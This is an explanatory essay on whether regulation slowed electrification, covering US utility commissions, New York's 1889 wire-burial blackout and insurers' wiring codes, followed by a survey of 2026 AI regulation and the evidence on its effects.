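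Evidence from the 1930s is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of capture, in which commissions let private companies charge full monopoly prices. Kitchens and Jaworski, in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, gathered household prices from more than 15,000 markets. The price difference between private and publicly owned suppliers was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940. Under full monopoly pricing it should have been large, unless the public suppliers were overcharging too. Kitchens and Jaworski suggest that the possibility of a change in ownership helped restrain prices.

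### Why some states moved first

Two studies of why some states adopted commissions early used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state without a commission will adopt one in the next period, given its characteristics.

Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, found that wealthier states, states with capacity shortages and states where fewer homes had electricity adopted regulation earlier. Strong manufacturing and coal-mining industries also made adoption more likely. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, found that the pattern of adoption fitted a motive of protecting existing investment from corrupt cities better than one of creating monopoly profits. In Neufeld's data, states with more capacity per person adopted regulation earlier.

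Both findings can be true if industrial states had a lot of plant and even more demand for it. But they would distort a study of investment in opposite directions, because a state short of plant was likely to build quickly whatever the law, and a state with plenty was likely to build slowly.

Neither study measures the effects of commissions. A legislature could create a commission to encourage investment without investment increasing. The companies' support doesn't show what effect commissions had either. As Troesken points out in *Why Regulate Utilities?*, a law that producers want can also be good for the public.

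### Borrowing costs

If commissions protected investors, companies should have been able to borrow more cheaply. Hausman and Neufeld (2002) tested this in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, using data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919. State regulation lowered borrowing costs, but only slightly.

A small reduction in interest rates would not have paid for many power stations. For example, a company with $1 million invested, half of it borrowed, and annual revenue of $250,000 would save $1,250 a year, or 0.5 per cent of its revenue, if its interest rate fell by a quarter of a percentage point.

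The bond data leave out companies too small or too weak to sell bonds, and they cover a decade that includes the First World War. Commissions may also have changed how companies raised money. Taggart's *Effects of Regulation on Utility Financing* found such an effect mainly in the early years of state commissions. If companies borrowed more relative to their share capital, their bonds became riskier, and a simple comparison of interest rates would understate how much the commission had helped them.

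Hausman and Neufeld also found higher output in states with regulation. That fits the contract explanation, but the states that regulated early in Jarrell's study already produced 25 per cent more per person than those that regulated later, before they had commissions.

### Investment in power stations

Lyon and Wilson measured investment by how fast private companies' generating capacity grew between the federal electrical censuses, taken every five years from 1902 to 1937. Their data included 293 state-level observations. They controlled for growth in city population and manufacturing, how heavily companies used their existing plant, and each state's existing capacity per city resident. They counted a commission as effective three years after the law that created it.

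The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. The ranges in the table are approximate and come from the standard errors Lyon and Wilson report.

| Comparison | Change in five-year capacity growth, in percentage points | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Across states | −6 | −32 to +20 |
| Each state with its own past, allowing for national trends | −46 | −93 to +1 |

The second comparison removes permanent differences between states, and Lyon and Wilson prefer it for good statistical reasons. Capacity in states without a commission grew by about 120 per cent in five years, so a loss of 46 percentage points would cut the growth rate by more than a third. A version that let the effect vary with city growth gave a loss of 51 points for a state with average city growth, and a much larger loss for states with fast-growing cities.

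Lyon and Wilson read this as support for capture, since a protected monopoly sells less at a higher price and needs less plant. The result alone is too weak to support that conclusion. The 46-point estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, although the version that includes city growth is more significant. Lyon and Wilson took the three-year delay from earlier studies. Other delays gave results in the same direction, but the size and precision of the effect varied somewhat.

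Almost every state eventually created a commission, so the early adopters partly serve as the comparison group for the later ones. If a commission's effect grew over time, the estimate could be badly wrong, even after allowing for national trends.

In Lyon and Wilson's simple averages, investment rates were lower under state commissions for city-owned plants as well as private ones. City-owned plants have no shareholders who would gain from monopoly prices, so something besides capture may have contributed, such as the general slowdown in growth as networks matured.

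Lower investment also does not necessarily mean less electricity. A company that connected several towns in one system needed fewer generators, and a commission could refuse to approve duplicate stations. Lyon and Wilson partly answer this objection in a footnote reporting that output growth also slowed after states adopted regulation. That agrees with Jarrell and seems to conflict with Hausman and Neufeld, though regulated states could have had both higher output and slower growth.

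### The speed of electrification

Lyon and Wilson calculate that the average regulated state would have had 75 per cent more private generating capacity in 1937 without state regulation. Their estimates range from 2 per cent more for New Hampshire to 195 per cent more for fast-growing California. Capacity across their whole sample grew by an average of 86 per cent every five years. At that rate, a 75 per cent increase would take about four and a half years, though it would take longer at the slower rate of the 1930s.

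That is a large delay, comparable to the longest one could plausibly blame on Britain's 1882 Act, but it is much less certain because the simpler comparison across states finds almost no effect. The other studies don't provide a better estimate. Small savings on interest might have sped up building a little, and higher prices might have slowed the spread of electricity. None of the studies shows a large acceleration that holds up after accounting for selection.

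The studies of state regulation measure prices, profits, borrowing, capacity and output, but not how quickly homes got electricity after a state created a commission. City households gained electricity in large numbers after 1910, according to *Commonalities*, a comparison of rural electrification with rural internet access. Most commissions began work in the 1910s, but electric light was also getting cheaper and better for other reasons.

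Most farms still had no power line in the mid-1930s, when almost every state had a commission. Companies had ignored farms because lines were expensive and each mile brought in few customers, and price regulation did little to change that.

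## Did safety rules slow electrification?

Safety rules probably slowed electrification very little overall, although a safety order in New York put out many of the city's street lamps in the winter of 1889–90. The order affected companies that hung high-voltage arc-lighting wires on poles, but not Edison's buried low-voltage network, which more than doubled its lamps between 1890 and 1892. Insurers' wiring rules and Britain's safety regulations seem to have had even less effect, though nobody has measured it properly.

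### New York's order to bury the wires

In 1884 the New York legislature ordered the state's largest cities to have all telegraph, telephone and lighting wires underground by 1 November 1885. City governments were to take down any left overhead. The companies were reluctant to comply because poles were much cheaper than trenches. According to a City University of New York history of New York City's 1888 blizzard, several lighting companies competed there and rarely shared poles. By 1886 more than 1,500 arc lamps lit the city's streets.

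The legislature soon accepted that nobody could meet the deadline. In 1885 it set up a board of three commissioners of electrical subways, the term then used for underground wire conduits. A company could propose its own conduits, but if the commissioners had no suitable plan within 60 days, they had to devise one and could make every company use it. They could also exempt thinly populated districts and places where burying wires was impracticable.

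A third law, in 1887, added the mayor and renamed the body the Board of Electrical Control. When a street's conduits were ready, the Board would give the companies 90 days to move their wires. Nobody could put up a new overhead wire without a permit from the Board.

The companies could bury their wires only as fast as the Board provided conduits. The New York Supreme Court's *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889) records that the Board had neither provided enough conduits for the two main arc-lighting companies, Brush and United States Illuminating, nor let them build conduits to their own plans.

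The companies obstructed the laws too. Jay Gould, head of the telegraph company Western Union, was among the businessmen who won injunctions against enforcement. Brush threatened to leave the city if forced to bury its wires.

The laws also held up a company that wanted to bury its wires. The New York Electric Lines Company got the city's permission to lay underground wires in 1883 but did not ask to open the streets until July 1886. The city refused because the subway commissioners had not approved the company's plans. In *People Ex Rel. New York Electric Lines Co. v. Squire* (1888), the state's highest court upheld the refusal, reasoning that a legislature cannot sign away its power to protect the public, even in a franchise. The dispute ended only in May 1892, with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *People ex Rel. New York Electric Lines Company v. Squire*. The company was responsible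 for the delay before 1886, but resolving the dispute under the new system took nearly six more years.

At least one customer lost his electric light before the deaths of October 1889. In January 1889 he signed a contract with the West Side Electric Light & Power Company and had his premises wired. After about six weeks of service, the city cut the connection because the company had used an overhead wire without a permit. The New York Court of Common Pleas later held that he still owed for the wiring unless he could prove damages of his own. It is unknown how many other customers were in his position.

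### The deaths of 1888 and 1889

The overhead wires were dangerous and unreliable. In April 1888 a 15-year-old pedlar named Streiffer grabbed one dangling over East Broadway, and it killed him. Mandelstam, in *Invisible but Essential*, a teaching guide from the city's records department, quotes a newspaper editorial whose writer thought it almost a pity that the victim was not a millionaire, since then the wires might have been put underground. In the blizzard a month earlier, poles fell all over the city and most of the electric companies shut down, leaving people with gas and candles.

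On 8 October 1889 a live wire killed a lineman, Charles Erdmann. The next day the Board told the lighting companies to stop using overhead wires until its expert had certified them as safe. According to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*, Mayor Hugh Grant told the Board he "would not care if all the electric lights in the city stopped" if the alternative was being responsible for a death.

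On 11 October a Western Union lineman, John Feeks, died among the wires at Chambers and Centre Streets in front of a lunchtime crowd of thousands. His body hung there for more than an hour. Telegraph wires carried only weak currents of their own, but one that touched a lighting wire could be just as deadly.

The next day Grant ordered the commissioner of public works, Thomas Gilroy, to remove every badly insulated lighting wire. On the evening of 14 October the Brush and United States companies' lights went out. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes 2004) quotes a headline of the time that put the loss at more than a thousand lights.

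The companies won an injunction that let the city take wires down only where conduits were ready, or after telling the company what was wrong and giving it time to make repairs. An appeals court reversed the injunction before the end of the year, and Gilroy's men went back to cutting wires.

### The law that put the lamps out

The appeal judges held that the burial laws did not let Grant or the Board order the removals, because the conduits were not ready. Gilroy could still act under the much older law of public nuisance. The presiding judge wrote that "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure," and the court held that any citizen could remove a badly insulated high-voltage wire from a public street without warning its owner.

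The 1887 law let companies keep existing overhead wires until there were conduits to move them into, as long as the wires were safe. This mattered a lot to the companies because nuisance law gave them no time to move the wires.

The companies blamed the Board, which they said had refused permits for repairs. The judges gave this little weight because the companies had never asked a court to order the permits, and by August the Board had agreed to let them replace old wires. The only remaining dispute was whether the new wires could be thicker and carry more current. The New York Supreme Court was ruling on written statements before any trial, so its account of the companies' negligence is not conclusive. Still, both sides seem to have been at fault. The city had demanded that wires be buried without providing enough conduits, and the companies had let wires they were still entitled to use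 become lethal.

### How much light New York lost

The thousand or so lamps that went out in October equaled about two-thirds of the city's arc street lamps in 1886. The share of lamps then in use was probably lower, since the total had likely grown since 1886.

The second round of cutting did more damage. Papers Past's *Electric Lighting*, a press report that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in February 1890, cites a cablegram, probably from December, saying that the Brush company had dismissed all its men, about 500, and that the city was preparing to go back to gas. The report concluded that public electric lighting in New York had "utterly collapsed".

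That was an exaggeration. In 1899 the Consolidated Gas Company's bid for the city's lighting included the streets that the Brush and United States companies were then lighting. The arc lamps had therefore come back, but none of these accounts gives the date, so we know only that the darkness lasted for part of the winter. The loss was tiny nationally, since even 1,500 lamps would have been only 0.6 per cent of the arc lamps in the United States in 1890.

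The wires did not all disappear at once either. According to CUNY's history, all the poles came down over the next few years, but Mandelstam says many lines stayed on poles and rooftops for decades. Mandelstam's account fits better with the city's records, which show that the Board issued temporary permits because demand was growing so fast.

Edison's supply company had buried its wires from the start, so it had no overhead wires to take down. The table uses figures from the Edison Electric Illuminating Company of New York's *November Memorandum* of 1892.

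| 1 November | Incandescent lamps | Arc lamps | Motors (horsepower) | Gross earnings, January to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 56,995 | 169 | 573 | $280,000 |
| 1891 | 85,772 | 582 | 1,780 | $507,000 |
| 1892 | 132,344 | 1,433 | 3,533 | $734,000 |

Some of Edison's new arc lamps may have only replaced ones that the other companies had lost. The figures begin a year after the blackout, so they can't show whether Edison's growth sped up because of it. They do show that the strictest enforcement in the city's history did not stop a system that already met the rules from growing.

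On 2 January 1890, while the city was still cutting down the wires of Edison's rivals, a short circuit on one of his underground cables started a fire that partly destroyed the Pearl Street station. The supply company's own history, *Introduction of Edison Service* (1922), calls this the only serious interruption in forty years and says that not one customer left.

Arc lighting kept growing in New York State as a whole, where central stations earned $2.3 million from it in 1890 and $4.9 million in 1902. Its share of their income fell from 54 to 29 per cent because incandescent lighting grew five-fold. The state figures include many towns that the burial laws did not cover, so they are weak evidence of what happened in the city.

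Two accounts suggest that the accidents did not frighten most people away from electricity, though neither measures demand. Sullivan (1995), in *Fearing electricity*, describes a panic that peaked in 1889 but finds that most New Yorkers were unwilling to give up the technology. In an interview republished by Pocket, a historian says that people took to electric light almost immediately, and points out that gas was dangerous too. Comparing sign-ups in the months before and after Feeks died would help, but the Edison memorandum does not go back that far.

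### Edison's alternative

Thomas Edison thought burying the wires was the wrong remedy. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (November 1889), he argued that no insulation could hold back a high-voltage current for long, and that underground the current would leak into neighbouring wires and travel along them into houses and shops. Explosions became common in the new conduits that winter, and one threw several tons of paving into the air. They seemed to support Edison, but the likely cause was gas that had leaked in from the mains, and the spark that lit it was not always electrical.

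Edison wanted the city to limit voltage instead and enforce the limit with inspectors, as it already did with the pressure in steam boilers. He would have capped continuous current at 600 or 700 volts. He could hardly name a safe level for alternating current and said he would like to prohibit it altogether. According to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*, the president of the city's Board of Health also decided, within days of Feeks's death, that the law should limit the strength of currents.

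Edison also stood to gain from the rule he wanted, which would have outlawed most of his competitors. His network never went above 220 volts, while his rivals' lines ran at 1,000 to 3,000. The Edison interests owned patents on an alternating system, but he wrote that he had objected to buying them and had so far kept the company from selling the system, which suggests he believed what he said. The archive's description of *Electric Light*, an 1889 file in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, mentions documents on the electrocution experiments of Harold P. Brown, a New York engineer, and on the alternating-current controversy.

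A ban on alternating current would also have missed the main cause of the street deaths. Jonnes describes the arc lamps as running on alternating current, but Edison explained in his essay that nearly all arc-lighting dynamos produced an uneven current that flowed in one direction. The historian in the Pocket interview says that the accidents of 1888 and 1889 involved arc-lighting wires. Those wires were dangerous because they carried current at about 2,000 volts and their insulation was worn.

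The voltage cap was a more serious proposal because it would have covered the arc circuits. Companies usually put forty 50-volt lamps on one circuit, which required 2,000 volts. Edison suggested splitting the lamps into four circuits of ten, which would have cut the voltage to 500 but, by his estimate, taken two and a half times as much copper. An arc company could perhaps have paid for that.

The 700-volt cap would have been much more expensive for central stations. In 1896 Edison's own supply company began experimenting with sending alternating current across Manhattan at 2,400 volts. The copper needed to carry the same power with the same loss is inversely proportional to the square of the voltage, so at 700 volts the line would have needed (2,400 ÷ 700)², or nearly twelve times, as much. In November 1898 the company started sending high-voltage alternating current between its stations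 through the conduits under Broadway. By 1917 direct-current generators made up only about 5 per cent of the capacity of American central stations.

The voltage limit Edison recommended in 1889 would probably have been the most damaging safety rule anyone seriously proposed. If New York had adopted it and other cities had followed, it could have held back large power systems until it was repealed. Edison was the country's most famous electrical expert, the public was at its most frightened, and supporters of the limit could point to real deaths. New York instead kept its rule requiring companies to bury their wires, which cost money and caused delay but let them raise the voltage as insulation improved.

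### Rules that made electric light insurable

Fire insurers could refuse to cover a building if they thought its wiring was unsafe, though they could not shut off its lights. Few shop or warehouse owners would install electric light if it meant losing their insurance, but they could have both if an inspector approved the wiring.

New York's insurers, through their Board of Fire Underwriters, adopted wiring rules on 12 January 1882, almost eight months before Pearl Street opened. Only some of the district had light on the first night, partly because the insurers' one qualified inspector could not keep up. According to the newspaper report in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, fitting meters and connecting wires also contributed to the delay. The company had to open a night school because it could not find enough people who knew how to wire a building.

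Inspection under the insurers' rules delayed Pearl Street's customers by a few weeks or months at most. By 1 December 1882 the company had installed 5,228 lamps, and 3,144 of them, or 60 per cent, were in use. A year after the station opened, only 73 per cent were in use, so many lamps were idle for reasons other than waiting for inspection.

The rules dealt with dangers that the industry was only just discovering. A fuse is a weak link that melts and breaks the circuit when too much current flows. In the first year, wiremen put a fuse on only one of the two wires in each circuit, and not always on the same one. If the unfused wires of two circuits both touched the ground, current could pass between them without going through a fuse. After some bad experiences, the company began to fuse both wires.

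Gas fittings were another hazard. Wiremen often wound electric wires around existing gas chandeliers, and in thunderstorms sparks jumped between the two. The sparks once drove nervous guests out of a hotel. Luther Stieringer, a former gas plumber who worked with Edison, then devised a joint that insulated the chandelier from the gas pipe. Companies had some reason to fix such faults on their own, but customers could not tell good wiring from bad, and one fire could damage the whole industry's reputation.

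Insurers in other American districts endorsed the New York rules, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and others agreed on a single set, the National Electrical Code. By then the country had thousands of central stations, so the industry evidently did not need a national code to grow quickly. The single code had a more modest benefit: manufacturers could make one kind of switch for the whole country, and electricians could move to another city without learning new rules.

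Testing laboratories took the same idea further. In 1894 William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected wiring at the Chicago world's fair for insurers, founded what became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested products before they were installed, so inspectors no longer had to assess every socket and cable themselves. This eased the bottleneck that had troubled Pearl Street.

In 1882, the Phoenix Fire Office, a London insurance company, and the Society of Telegraph Engineers, the electrical engineers' professional body, each issued wiring rules in Britain. Since both countries started with private wiring rules in the same year, those rules are a poor explanation for the gap that opened between them.

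Insurers could still cause problems. The Edison company's memorandum of November 1892 mentions that the company had settled a "difference" with the insurers, who had resumed granting certificates, but it doesn't give the cause or length of the dispute. Even so, the company had 54 per cent more incandescent lamps at the start of that month than a year earlier.

These wiring codes plausibly helped electricity spread, since they made wired buildings easier to insure, but nobody seems to have measured their effect. The New York rules spread from one insurance district to another over about fifteen years, so a historian with good local records could in principle estimate the effect by comparing fires, insurance premiums and new connections in districts that adopted the rules early and late.

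### The Board of Trade's regulations

Edison thought Britain handled safety better than New York. He quoted section 6 of the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which let the Board of Trade make safety regulations with the same force as the terms of a company's licence or order. Local authorities could add by-laws, but only with the Board's approval. New York had no law this clear, and Edison complained that officials who wanted to act could not work out who had the authority. The court case supports his complaint, since Gilroy relied on a power that every citizen had.

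The British regulations bound companies through their licences and orders, which almost nobody was using before 1888. These regulations did not apply to firms that ran wires over the rooftops without an order. In the 1880s the regulations could therefore have slowed supply only by discouraging companies from building under an order.

There is little sign that safety rules slowed electrification. The voltage limits in the first orders were low enough to hinder anyone who wanted to distribute power over a distance. Yet safety was not among the main demands of the companies' delegation in November 1884, and even Gordon, who would surely have complained if the regulations had been a serious burden, approved of them.

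The Board also became more flexible when a company had a reason to use high voltage. It let Ferranti build a main from Deptford that carried about five times the voltage of the arc circuits New York cut down in the winter of 1889–90. Something other than Britain's safety rules therefore kept large power stations out of London.

The Grosvenor Gallery fire of November 1890 left Ferranti's customers without light for two months, though no official had ordered a shutdown. This one company's accident may have kept its customers in the dark for as long as Grant's order kept the streets of New York dark. Any estimate of the lighting lost to safety rules should also count the lighting those rules saved by preventing fires like this one.

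## What rules do AI developers face in 2026, and has their effect on progress been measured?

In the European Union and the United States, developers of the most capable AI models mainly have to document their safety work, publish some of it and report serious incidents. No law in either place requires them to get approval before releasing a model, though in June 2026 the American government forced one company to withdraw a model for almost three weeks. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these rules has slowed AI research. Existing studies measure how Italy's brief loss of access to ChatGPT and Europe's data-protection law affected use, investment and new products.

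### Duties on developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems that do a particular risky job. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

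The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to withdraw a model. Most leading companies agreed to follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

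The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In June 2026 the EU postponed their start dates from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, one reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The EU had set a compliance date before the standards were ready, much as New York had ordered wires underground before it had conduits.

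Companies that found the high-risk rules too heavy got little more than extra time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The postponement did not help the developers of the largest models, whose duties started on schedule.

In the United States, AI developers' duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits.

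| Rule | Main duties | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; risk tests and incident reports for the largest models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, records, human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
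| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Passed, due to start in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, plus outside audits | Passed, audits not yet started |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Similar, plus audits by licensed evaluators | Before Congress |

The California law is easy to comply with. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI satisfies it with a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and that the state cannot realistically demand more. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, wants stronger federal rules but thinks California was sensible to regulate lightly.

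Illinois's audits could be more demanding, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock predicts that auditors will compete to cause developers the least trouble, though no audits have happened yet.

### Who can stop a release?

China is the main country that requires companies to get official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. Since August 2023, providers there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The United States still relied on voluntary cooperation in early June 2026. An executive order that month asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gave officials no power to block anything (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window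 for Frontier Models*, 2026).

About ten days later, on 12 June, the government still used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Officials worried about the model's hacking abilities. In practice, Anthropic, an American AI company that the administration had clashed with before, had to withdraw the model from everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day, after the public had been without the model for 19 days.

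Bullock calls the authority the government used "potentially legally questionable" and says Anthropic got no due process. He takes no position on whether the decision was wise, since that depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was.

The stoppage clearly slowed use of the model, but it is little evidence of slower research, because Anthropic still had the model and could presumably keep working with most of it. A waiting period has a similar effect. If a company finishes a model every four months and holds each one back for 30 days, the public gets every model 30 days late but still gets a new one every four months. Research slows only if the wait deprives the company of something it needs for the next model, such as revenue or what it learns from users.

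### The federal bills

In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for similar federal duties and federal supervision of auditors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

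The main dispute was over how many state laws the draft would have cancelled. The draft covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of a model. Bullock writes that if this had meant only the California, New York and Illinois laws, most safety advocates would probably have supported the draft or stayed neutral, because the federal duties would have replaced the state ones. He thinks courts would read the phrase more broadly, but no existing preemption law uses it, so there is no precedent. He concludes that Congress should not pass the draft as written.

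Obernolte and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its duties vary with the developer's size, and it covers audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would still preempt the three state laws.

On 16 October *Politico* published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question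 without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as safe. Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. That seems right for state courts, but for the federal government it depends on whether officials could still use export controls, as they did in June without going to court first.

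Hashim criticizes the draft, but he says its provisions on company security and on AI systems that escape their developer's control are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

On 29 September, the administration announced another executive order and an accord with the AI industry. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

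### Permits for data centres

In the United States, cities and counties largely decide through zoning whether a company can build a data centre, and none of these bills settles that question. This zoning power is the nearest modern equivalent of a council's control over its streets. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House's framework would stop states from regulating AI development but leave their zoning power over AI infrastructure intact.

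Local governments have used this power. In March 2025 Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, ended the rule that let developers build them in some zones without a vote. That August the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centre applications for a year, and Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large data centre project.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that met local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Opponents had blocked $18 billion of these and delayed $46 billion. The total counts announced projects, so it doesn't measure how much investment the country lost. Developers often consider several sites for one project, and a project that one town refuses may be built in another. The Tucson developer, for example, continued with its plan outside the city limits.

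Experience in other countries also suggests that refusing new data centres can take years to have an effect, or can just move construction elsewhere. Ireland's energy regulator tightened the rules for connecting data centres to the grid in 2021, which in practice stopped new connections around Dublin. But data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, because sites that already had connections were filling up. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and much of the new construction went across the border to Johor in Malaysia.

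Nobody has estimated how much computing power AI developers have lost to local refusals. Doing so would require tracking what happened to each refused project and separating the effect of refusals from that of shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections.

### Products that reached Europe late

The clearest effects on use are products that companies launched in the EU months after launching them elsewhere.

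| Product | First release | EU release | Gap | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition rules for digital platforms |

None of these cases involved the AI Act, so they are weak evidence of its effect. The gaps also overstate the effect of the other laws. Apple Intelligence started in English only and reached European iPhones in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Meta would probably have needed some months to bring its assistant to Europe regardless of the law.

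All three are delays in use, but one other case could have affected research. In 2024 Meta published the weights of its Llama models that could handle images, but its licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. Researchers there could not legally build on those models, though they could use others.

### Italy without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. The order came without warning and covered one country, so it made a good natural experiment.

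Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban using hourly records of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italian programmers' output with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools that get round internet blocks rose, as did use of one such tool, Tor.

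A loss of half of two days' output equals one day's work, or about 5 per cent of the working days in the four weeks of the ban. Even that may be too high, because ChatGPT was only four months old and it is hard to believe that Italian programmers already depended on it for half their output.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study by the same economists, covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a quite different result. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. So the Italian evidence doesn't support a confident estimate of how much the block reduced productivity, even for programmers. It does suggest that people start getting around a block on a popular product within days. It can't show what a permanent ban would do. It also can't show how a ban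 would affect the speed of AI research, because OpenAI did its research outside Italy.

### What data-protection law did

Economists have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, more than any other European digital law.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture funding in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to American ventures, European ventures made 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week and raised 39.6 per cent less per deal. The data end only a few months after the law took effect, when some investors may just have been waiting to see how it worked.

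The comparison can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a month and the law moves eight of Europe's deals to America. Europe then has 92 and America 108, so Europe seems to be 15 per cent behind, although it lost 8 per cent of its deals and the worldwide total did not change.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by about half. They argue that the loss of new apps matters more than it seems, because nobody can predict which ones will be hits. But almost any app in the store could have European users, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison, and its estimates rely heavily on timing.

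Demirer and colleagues' *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) is the study closest to AI because it measures computing, using seven years of records from a large cloud provider. After the GDPR, firms in the EU stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less processing than comparable American firms, as if the law had made data about 20 per cent more expensive. The law was partly meant to reduce the storage of personal data, so not all of that fall is a loss.

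These studies make it plausible that a broad data law can reduce investment and new products by more than a few per cent. Their estimates don't apply to the rules for the most capable models, because the GDPR covers almost every firm that handles personal data, including small ones that can't afford a lawyer, while SB 53 puts its main duties on a few very rich companies. The EU's high-risk rules are more like the GDPR, but they have not taken effect.

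### Forecasts of the AI Act's cost

In 2021, before the AI Act passed, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the cost estimates behind the forecast, replied that the forecast misused them. The estimated compliance overhead of up to 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms starting from nothing. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk, which would put the overhead at about 1 to 2.5 per cent of all spending on AI.

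The two forecasts of the AI Act's effect differ by a factor of about ten. Neither is a measurement, and nobody can check them against results until the high-risk rules apply.

### Research on the most capable models

No one appears to have measured how the EU's duties on general-purpose models, or the state laws, have affected the pace of AI research. The rules are very new, and they cover so few developers that a statistical comparison would have little data. Those developers also sell the same models everywhere, so there is no comparison group outside the rules. Several of them were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, so they would have had part of the compliance cost anyway.

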